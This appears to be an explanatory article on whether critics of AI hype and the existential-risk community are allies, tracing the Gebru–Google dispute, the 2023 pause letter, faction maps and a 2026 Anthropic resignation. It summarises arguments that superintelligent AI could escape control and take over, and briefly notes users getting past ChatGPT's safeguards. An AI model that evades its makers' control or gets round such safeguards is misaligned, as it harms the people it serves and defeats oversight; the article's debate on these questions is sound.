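# Critics of AI hype and the existential-risk community: allies or opponents?

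## Who criticises what, and what would make them allies

Critics of AI hype and the existential-risk community are two loose groups that warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI). Hype critics complain that companies oversell AI and that this is already doing harm. The existential-risk community fears that future systems, more capable than today's, could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. The two groups often oppose the same companies and sometimes want the same laws. They also attack each other, and many hype critics regard talk of extinction as more hype.

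Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is among the best-known hype critics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he repeated his August 2023 warning that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) may prove a financial dud. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow wrote in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) that AI is not intelligent, that current techniques will not make it intelligent, and that worrying about intelligent AI is "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, called for outside intervention against the leading AI companies because he thinks their commitment to an imaginary goal has left them unable to reform themselves.

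On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to literally true. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance above 10% within the next decade, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system safe.

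### The terms

AI hype means claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence and serve those who make them. A hype critic is someone whose main complaint is that companies oversell AI and that this causes harm now. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, internetofbugs, a self-described sceptic, listed harms including disinformation, fake intimate images, court filings that cite invented cases and faulty facial recognition.

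An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Some researchers also use the term for threats to the existence of a particular community. The existential-risk community consists of the researchers, campaigners and funders who treat existential risk from AI as a leading problem. Much of their worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Promoters are people who want AI built and spread fast with little regulation. Journalists also call them "boosters" or "accelerationists".

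Two research fields overlap with the two groups but are not the same as them. AI ethics studies bias, accountability, labour and other social effects of AI systems in use. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from causing serious harm. A researcher can measure bias in hiring software without having an opinion on whether the industry is a bubble, and many safety researchers work on systems already on sale.

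The debate has its own vocabulary. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains it through the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks even a small chance that AI destroys the people of the distant future should rank with climate change. The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Richard Seymour made it in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Criti-hype is Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that attacks a technology while accepting and spreading inflated claims about it. The normal-technology view, held by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that AI will change society at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

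### Two claims that come apart

The claim that companies oversell AI is different from the claim that the arguments for existential risk are wrong, though the same person often makes both in the same article. The first concerns products that people can buy today and promises about the next few years. The existential-risk argument concerns a kind of system that nobody has yet built, and its best-known version is conditional. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares, which applies if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone can accept that thesis and also think the year's product launches were nonsense.

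The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* breaks the book's case into explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Whether a chatbot works well or invents court cases neither proves nor refutes these premises. A reviewer in Lawfare thought the argument depended on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Even accepting all of the industry's marketing would not settle these questions.

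The claims are linked through timing. If today's systems are much weaker than their makers say, superintelligence is probably further off and the danger is less urgent, but it may still be real. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a deliberately minimal case for worrying. It starts from the premise that superintelligence is a matter of time, since nothing in principle rules it out, and that premise doesn't depend on how good current models are. The essay also includes a useful question for people who dismiss the risk: do they think the probability is negligible, or do they think we should ignore it even though it isn't? Unlike the first answer, which is a belief about the world, the second is a view about what to do under uncertainty.

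Since a person can say yes or no to each claim separately, there are four positions, and real people hold all of them.

| | Existential risk from AI is a serious problem | Existential risk from AI is not a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies oversell today's AI** | Safety researchers who doubt language models; Gary Marcus, close to the line | Cory Doctorow, Cal Newport, Melanie Mitchell |
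| **Today's AI is roughly as powerful as its makers say** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen; Yann LeCun, close to the line |

Marcus falls near the boundary between the two upper cells, because he fears reckless firms with powerful machines and expects deaths, but doubts extinction. Which cell he belongs in depends on how much weight one gives to a permanent loss of control short of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he told readers to stop worrying about extinction by 2030. He wrote that machines are not superintelligent now, though the claim that they are is "presumably true eventually", and that he does not believe they are trying to take over or will any time soon. His sharpest objection is to the last step of the argument, because he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication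 how a motive plus superintelligence leads to the death of every last human. Yet he also praised the Yudkowsky and Soares book as a call to take AI risk seriously, and headed his post *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* with "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus replied in *Two dire warnings* (2026) that Coxon had the timing wrong, but found the account of thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

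A commenter under Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* is a clearer example. The commenter, a self-described "LLM-skeptical superintelligence safety researcher", agreed with Newport that large language models (LLMs, the technology behind today's chatbots) are not on the path to superintelligence and that superintelligence will not arrive within five years, but "strenuously" disagreed that this was a reason to stop talking about it.

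In the bottom right cell, Andreessen, a venture capitalist, believes AI can save the world and that the obstacles are panic and overregulation. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed that human-level AI was coming but, as *Can Humanity Survive AI* records, said in a public debate, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." He also thought language models were a dead end, which puts him partly among the sceptics about current products. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Yudkowsky are both in the bottom left. Amodei has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" but is building the technology anyway, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence. People in the same cell share the beliefs the table sorts by, but they can still be bitter opponents over what to do.

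Readers do slide from one claim to the other. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall described AI critics, most of them left-leaning, who immediately dismissed Coxon's warning as more industry scaremongering. Marshall also dismissed the extinction percentages, because he thought the people offering them had no way to estimate them. But he considered the critics' reflex too comfortable. Distrust of a company is a reason to check what its employees say, but the checking still has to be done.

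### Three sides, not two

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an August 2023 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the debate is hard to follow because it has three sides, while most public controversies have two. The essay calls them "boosters", "doomers" and "realists", which correspond roughly to promoters, the existential-risk community and hype critics. On almost every important question, it argues, two sides agree against the third, and which two depends on the question.

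Promoters of AI say that too much regulation would be a greater threat than too little. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who agree on very little else, would both reject that claim. Marcus has stayed on their side of this question. In October 2026 he told Fox Business that AI will lead to deaths and that letting the companies police themselves is not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

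Hype critics and AI's promoters both doubt that existential risk deserves much worry at present. They argued the same side in June 2023 at the Munk Debate, a Canadian public debate series. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom the essay counts as a realist, argued against them. LeCun said that AI is a powerful tool whose problems engineers will solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term, and wanted attention for job losses and disinformation. The essay's author thought both made strong arguments but could not at first reconcile them. The two arguments don't fit together, although they reach the same conclusion.

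Promoters and the existential-risk community form the third pairing, because both say artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across most tasks) is likely within five years. They accuse hype critics of refusing to look at the evidence, while hype critics say the prediction is itself hype.

Readers of the essay quickly found problems with it. LeCun, supposedly a booster, thought AGI was a long way off. Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power, so he belongs in two camps. The largest omission was the heads of the leading AI companies, who say in public that AI is very dangerous and that they should build it. The author accepted much of this criticism and conceded having mixed up positions with people. The essay's categories describe individuals poorly, but they are more useful for predicting how people will divide on a particular question,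 and those predictions are usually right.

In the comments, the author also guessed at reactions to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Realists would back it as a start, boosters would oppose it for stifling innovation, and doomers would oppose it for missing the main danger. On that guess, promoters and the existential-risk community would have voted together while wanting opposite things, so a shared vote is weak evidence of an alliance.

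Other writers divide the debate differently, but none who has mapped it carefully seems to find only two sides. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also describes three, internetofbugs counts four, and McQue's guide for American public radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices.

### The stereotypes, and who is missing from them

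People still describe the debate as having two camps. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) set out the stereotype of each camp in order to challenge it. They call the camps Ethics and Alignment, capitalising the names to mark them as caricatures.

In the caricature, AI ethicists care mainly about social harms such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers. They trace these harms to unjust societies whose prejudices the technology amplifies, reject recent AI hype, and hold developers responsible for what they build. Alignment researchers, in the same caricature, care mainly about extinction. They see the danger as the technical problem of specifying complicated human goals in code, and they believe the hype. They regard the future as partly beyond developers' control, because geopolitics and competition drive it, and they are motivated by longtermism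 and by effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources one has.

Each stereotype combines a view about hype with a view about extinction. In the table above, Ethics fills the upper right cell and Alignment the lower left. This leaves out sceptics about language models who fear superintelligence, and promoters who do not fear it.

Bristow and colleagues add that people disagree about whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous, among other things. The answers correlate with the divide, but many people combine them in ways that fit neither camp. The divide doesn't follow party lines either. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* mentions an AI bill that put Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren on the same side. The usual labels are also misleading.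 "Near term" suggests that people who study discrimination are short-sighted, though discrimination is not about to end. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it singles out.

The paper acknowledges real differences between Alignment and Ethics. It suggests that one source is a disagreement about probability. Alignment expects that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while Ethics thinks the chance of this is negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Alignment's are mainly utilitarian and count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while Ethics gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But the paper also finds a good deal of common ground, including distrust of the companies' commitment to responsibility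 and support for many of the same policies.

The paper argues from published statements and does not survey how many people hold each combination of views. It withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every example. It also describes opponents of bridge-building as a minority but gives no figure. It does establish that mixed positions exist and that the stereotypes hide them. To explain why this matters in practice, it draws on research on political conflict, which finds that once people sort themselves into exclusive groups, quarrels escalate more easily and members who partly agree with the other side stop saying so.

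### Four tests of an alliance

Much of the argument over whether hype critics and the existential-risk community are allies comes from people meaning different things by "ally". Four tests distinguish these meanings.

1. Shared beliefs about the facts: do they expect the same things of AI, in what it can do, how fast it will improve and how likely it is to escape control?
2. Shared values: if they agreed on all the facts, would they agree about whose interests come first and what to give up for them?
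3. Shared opponents: do they want to stop or restrain the same companies, officials or policies?
4. Joint action: have they actually signed, lobbied, funded or campaigned together?

Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and Yudkowsky thinks it will kill us, but both want someone to stop the leading companies from pursuing it. People can also agree about facts and disagree about values: two researchers who each put the chance of catastrophe at 1% may disagree completely about whether that matters more than wrongful arrests this year. Members of a single group can disagree too. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* describes wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but much less agreement that this would mean extinction, or that the demands of Yudkowsky and Soares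 are sensible.

Joint action needs the least agreement of the four and is the easiest to check, because signatures and campaigns leave records. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems, alongside people who feared extinction. About two months later he declined to sign the one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Some who did sign were building the technology themselves. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he asked them, if they believed the danger was real, "why are you working on this at all?"

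## How the two groups came to be reported as rivals

The pause letter that Marcus signed in March 2023 set off an exchange that, according to Bristow and colleagues, brought wider attention to the tension between AI ethics and AI safety. The tension predated the letter. The letter's organisers cited a well-known paper that had already caused a public row with Google, which had nothing to do with extinction.

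### The paper and the departure from Google

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. The dispute was over a paper on large language models she had written with Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and others. Bender gave journalists a draft, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) sets out the four risks the paper described. First, training the models takes a great deal of electricity and money, so rich organisations get most of the benefit while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. Second, the training texts are so vast that nobody can properly check them for racist and sexist language. Third, companies focus their research on models that manipulate language without understanding it,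 because those models make money, and put less effort into other approaches. Fourth, people are fooled by fluent output, and mistakes in it can do serious damage, as in 2017, when police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The complaint about misdirected research effort resembles the later distraction claim, except that here the distraction was Google's investment in ever larger models.

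Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, gave a different account. He wrote to colleagues that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out too much relevant research, including recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not accept. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate her last day when she returned from holiday, but Google cut off her email before then. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

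Reporters covered this as a story about a researcher and her employer. In *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, Kahn (2020) wrote in Fortune that the departure raised questions about whether Google was trying to conceal ethical concerns. Bender lists press coverage on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page, including headlines about inequality in language models and about Gebru's last days at Google. MIT Technology Review's long account does not mention extinction or the researchers who were worried about it.

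The finished paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) advised developers to weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their data carefully, and look for research directions other than bigger models. The parrot of the title is a language model, which they regard as a device for stringing likely words together without understanding them. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, is listed as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

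By 2022 ethics and safety researchers were on bad terms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, recalls a November 2022 talk by the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, revolutionary groups that loathe each other although both want to get rid of the Romans. Häggström thinks the joke is overdone but contains more truth than one might wish.

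On 12 December, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander asked both communities to stop squabbling. Users had already found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards against drug recipes and racist slurs. Alexander argued that companies that cannot control their own systems cannot give either community what it wants. Each side can accept this argument for an alliance without accepting the other's forecasts.

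### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, on 28 March. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree to a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that ensured any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit compliance. The institute said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

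Most coverage focused on the six-month pause, but the letter also contained a longer list of demands for governments: new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. The case for these measures rested on four questions: whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. AI ethics researchers had been working on the first two issues for years.

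By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures, and the names on its list of prominent signatories are hard to sort into two camps. They include Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and the institute. They also include Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, Danielle Allen, who directed an ethics centre at Harvard, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which asked American regulators in the same week to stop new GPT releases.

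The trouble came from a footnote to the letter's opening sentence, which states that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote lists twelve works in alphabetical order, starting with *Stochastic Parrots* and then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. So the institute had cited a paper about machines that do not understand language to support a claim about AI that rivals human intelligence.

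### The reply of 31 March

Three days after the letter's release, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations they agreed with. In their view, the letter steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds", and such talk leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and to blame machines for what their builders do. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and described the institute as a longtermist organisation whose vision of the future included space colonies and trillions of digital people.

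They were nevertheless in favour of acting, and a good deal of what they wanted overlaps with the letter.

| The letter's demand or claim | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance systems for synthetic media | Agreed; they had proposed this in 2021 |
| "Unelected tech leaders" must not decide about AI | Agreed, but academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide either, and the people most affected should have a say |
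| Liability for harm that AI causes | Companies should answer for what their products put out |
| Auditing and certification | Companies should have to document and disclose training data and model designs |
| A six-month pause in training above GPT-4 | No endorsement; the race is a set of decisions driven by profit, and its speed is not the only thing people can choose |
| Institutions to help society cope with disruption | Rejected; build machines that work for people instead of adapting society to machines |

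The authors marked only the first two rows as points of agreement. The rows on liability and auditing come from comparing the two texts, and their wording on these points differs enough that a lawmaker could satisfy one party without satisfying the other. Still, a bill containing the measures in the first four rows would have given both parties something.

Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI, and named three: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They were right about workers and data, which the letter never mentions, but they overstated their case on synthetic media and power. The letter does ask about propaganda, call for watermarks, and object to leaving decisions to technology executives. However, it names no group of people whom AI is hurting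 today, while the reply lists migrants facing "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output, artists and gig workers.

The Future of Life Institute published its own defence on the same day, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The organisers denied that they were unconcerned about present harms. They listed discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration, damage to workers and environmental degradation as deeply concerning. They also pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act and for action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI, which is a measure against hype. They replied "That's OK" to readers who thought AGI was hype, and argued that systems are growing more powerful whatever one calls them. But they kept the disputed phrase, repeating that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety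 of tasks".

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, addressed the footnote. If the institute cites someone, he said, "it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter. This is a fair general rule about citation, but it works badly for *Stochastic Parrots*, because the sentence that cites it contains "human-competitive intelligence", one of the phrases the paper's authors put in scare quotes and rejected. Tegmark could accurately have said that the paper documents serious risks from systems which he, unlike its authors, considers human-competitive. That would have shown readers where the two sides disagreed.

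Reuters found other unhappy researchers. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work was also on the list, had a different objection. She has argued in her research that AI already in use could affect how people handle climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, and she said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was also cited, stood by the letter.

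Headline writers emphasized the conflict. Reuters wrote that the experts "disown" the campaign. Fox Business ran *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, with "fearmongering" also in the headline. In *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, PC Gamer wrote that the experts blasted the letter, but added below the headline that they "still want the way we approach AI tech to change dramatically", which is closer to the reply than the other two headlines are. Nearly every outlet also put Musk in its headline. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter, though PC Gamer reported that Musk's foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

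The letter did not lead to a pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

### Maps of the factions

Within days the press was describing the exchange as a dispute between factions. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published on the same day as the authors' reply, says the argument over AI's harms "has divided the tech industry into various factions". That description fits Gebru and Bender poorly, since Gebru was by then running her own research institute and Bender works at a university. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, from the same spring, describes "a small group of strange but influential subcultures". Its headline refers to "rival factions", but the article is more careful, warning that the subgroups are fairly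 fluid and that insiders disagree even about basic definitions.

In June 2023, a Fortune writer counted "at least three extremes": the people trying to ward off doomsday, Marc Andreessen, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a critic of large technology companies. The writer noted that Whittaker and Andreessen both connect bias in AI with older arguments about moderating social media, but draw opposite conclusions. Andreessen wants companies to reject what he calls "niche morality" and build as fast as they can. The writer also said the doomsday group "currently command the public A.I. narrative". This was an impression, not a count of articles, but hype critics' complaints that summer and a Nature editorial calling for an end to talk of doomsday suggest that many shared it.

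The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders drew the most detailed of the 2023 maps in Schneier on Security, dividing the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. They count Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio among the doomsayers, and group effective altruists, Musk and the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried with them. The reformers are the AI ethics researchers, including Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru. The warriors talk about competition and national security, some sincerely and some for money. Schneier and Sanders place Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in this group for seeking rules that small rivals could not afford, along with the investor Reid Hoffman, who wants to accelerate AI development.

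Schneier and Sanders openly agree with the reformers, and they describe warnings of extinction as "hype about hypothetical existential risks". But they also write that doomsayers and reformers share the conviction that AI must serve human interests, and they argue that a person who fears death by AI in the future should still object to AI that exploits people now.

Schneier and Sanders's factions leave out two kinds of people. One is the safety researcher who distrusts the companies and has no rich backers, since Schneier and Sanders present the doomsayers as a cause of the technology elite and point out that many of them are building AI at full speed. The other is the hype critic who complains that the products do not work. Reformers are defined by their worry about present harms, whatever they think of the technology's abilities, so Marcus would fit only partly. The omission was easy to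 overlook because Gebru and Bender are both AI ethics researchers and hype critics. After their reply, it was natural to mistake a quarrel between research fields for the whole relationship between people who think AI is oversold and people who think it could kill us.

Later guides, such as McQue's of September 2026, have moved away from fixed camps. Justen first gave his guide to the AI "tribes" as a talk for new AI journalists. To his credit, he disclosed that his employer, a centre that supports AI journalism, gets funding from Coefficient Giving, which he calls "a major player in this story". Reporters were therefore learning who the participants were from someone whose salary came partly from one of them.

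### Was there ever a whole to split?

In a July 2023 essay that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender wrote that two journalists had asked her about the apparent "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She objected to the word, telling them that the two had never been united. She considered the framing ahistorical and thought it obscured important research.

The events of 2020 and 2021 support Bender's correction. Gebru and Bender's project grew out of research on language technology and discrimination, their opponent was a company, and nobody left a common movement. As Aaronson said himself, his early belief that the two terms were synonyms was a newcomer's mistake. Like the word "schism", his Monty Python joke wrongly implies that the two communities split from one cause. But Bender's correction does not show that the communities are unconnected. Bristow and colleagues date the tensions to several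 years before ChatGPT and describe the two communities as overlapping. Häggström says he has aspired to work in both for more than a decade, though he admits that his intellectual contributions, and his heart, are mostly on the safety side.

He began his June 2024 essay expecting to find each side accusing the other of hogging attention, but the calls for the other side to withdraw from the debate came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He found little more from the safety side than a snide tweet by Yudkowsky in December 2020 and a remark by Hinton. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work, only about being told to stop their own.

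The person reporting this surprise does so honestly but has a stake in the answer, and I would not attribute what they saw entirely to good manners. Fortune thought the doomsday group dominated the public narrative, and a group in that position has little reason to ask anyone else to be quiet.

Häggström then asks why ethicists dismiss existential risk, but his argument here is weaker. He thinks they rarely give reasons, and that the reasons they do give don't hold up, so he looks for psychological causes: a habit of opening talks with jokes about *The Terminator*, and a politics of privileged and marginalised groups that doesn't easily account for a danger to everyone. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. His main example of a weak argument comes from his own opponent in a debate. His practical advice is more useful. Safety advocates, himself included, have defended their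 work by appealing to future generations. He now thinks they should mostly stop doing so in public, because the claim that AI could kill people alive today is simpler and doesn't depend on longtermism. That would remove one of the things Gebru and colleagues criticised in 2023.

Häggström himself divides the debate into ethics, safety and accelerationist camps, and he wants the first two to unite against the third. He used to find the idea of grouping safety with accelerationism "patently absurd", but the philosopher Émile Torres, who argues that both grew out of the same futurist movements, made him reconsider a little. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorse safety but race ahead anyway, and that safety researchers long avoided talking about slowing down. But he has no separate category for sceptics about the technology either, and he counts Melanie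 Mitchell, who argued against Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate, as an AI ethicist.

### A resignation in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that colleagues see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster, and argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

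Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to a plan for superintelligence. Stanciuc read the exchange as evidence of a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. Hopkins (2026) adds in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a personal newsletter, that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed Coxon, and that Coxon was optimistic about American companies agreeing to slow down together.

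The story reached far more people than the 2023 letter's footnotes had. *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, gives an audience of 100 million people, though Hopkins's similar figure of 104 million counts views, and one person can view a post many times. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), another Associated Press report, published by MPR News, led with Coxon's concerns about irresponsible development. Deutscher (2026) mentioned the wider argument in the headline, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. At the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the story had become "a lot more complicated", and the article's keywords include "AI fearmongering". Gebru and colleagues, from a very different political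 position, had also used the word "fearmongering" about the pause letter.

These headlines, much like the coverage of Gebru in 2020, are about an insider and a former employer. The hype critics' side appeared in commentary, such as Marcus's reply to Coxon and Marshall's complaint about critics who reflexively dismissed the warning. The two departures have more in common than those critics allow. Gebru and Coxon feared different things, but both left a leading AI company in public dispute with it, and both argued that such companies should not decide on their own what to build.

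### Which portrayals fit

"Rivals" fairly describes how Gebru and her co-authors saw the matter in 2023. Besides wanting a larger share of attention, they thought the institute's picture of AI was false and its philosophy dangerous. The word fits poorly with what Tegmark, the institute's staff and Häggström wrote, since all of them asked for work on both kinds of risk. A safety researcher's joke in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes this better than most of the maps: ethicists take safety people for accelerationists and hate them, accelerationists take them for ethicists and hate them, and safety people want to be friends with both. The joke is biased toward safety people, because wanting to be friends is easier for those who have not been the target of a citation like the one in the pause letter.

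Selective quotation has made the two groups seem further apart than they are. Hinton once said that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of leaving out that addition when they quoted Hinton in 2024. Similarly, headlines about experts who "slam" or "disown" the pause letter left out Gebru's side's support for watermarks and accountability, and its statement that "It is indeed time to act".

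The portrayals fail most clearly for someone like Dori-Hacohen, who objected to the letter, wanted more attention for ordinary harms, and had published research on how today's AI could worsen existential threats. Reuters accurately grouped her with the letter's critics, but her views fit neither Schneier and Sanders's factions nor Häggström's triangle.

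## The disagreement about what AI can do

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the phrase "human-competitive intelligence" in 2023. This was a factual claim about machines, and the machines have changed a good deal since. Hype critics also disagree among themselves about the facts. They make at least three complaints about overselling, and only some contradict the argument for existential risk.

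### Three complaints about overselling

The most sweeping complaint is that language models understand nothing and have little use. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna brought it to a wide audience in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which is also about the motives of the people selling AI. The complaint rests on Bender's linguistic argument that a language model learns only from the form of words, while meaning connects words to things in the world, so no amount of such training can teach a model what words mean. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and produce text are separate systems, which marketers lump together to create the illusion of one flexible learner. She considers claims about models' abilities unsupported because they extrapolate from a finite set of test questions without a theory of how the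 system gets its answers. In her view, testers who report "reasoning" may be mistaking word prediction for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is powerful and improving quickly. Their complaint is that people expect it to change society far too soon.

The narrowest complaint, which requires no theory of intelligence, is that companies exaggerate particular results. In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether Google's AI agents really built an operating system for $916. Narayanan has also said that whenever his team examined a company that blamed AI for layoffs, the company was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient excuse.

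For the existential-risk argument to work, AI must become far more capable than people before institutions have adapted, and must turn that ability into power over the world. Its makers must also fail to give it safe goals or keep it under control. Bender and Hanna deny that language models can become so capable. If they are right, the argument fails for language models, though it could still hold for another kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will rise but dispute the step from ability to power. They also think people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right goals. Someone who thinks only that companies exaggerate their results does not dispute any step of the argument.

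### Normal technology and AI 2027

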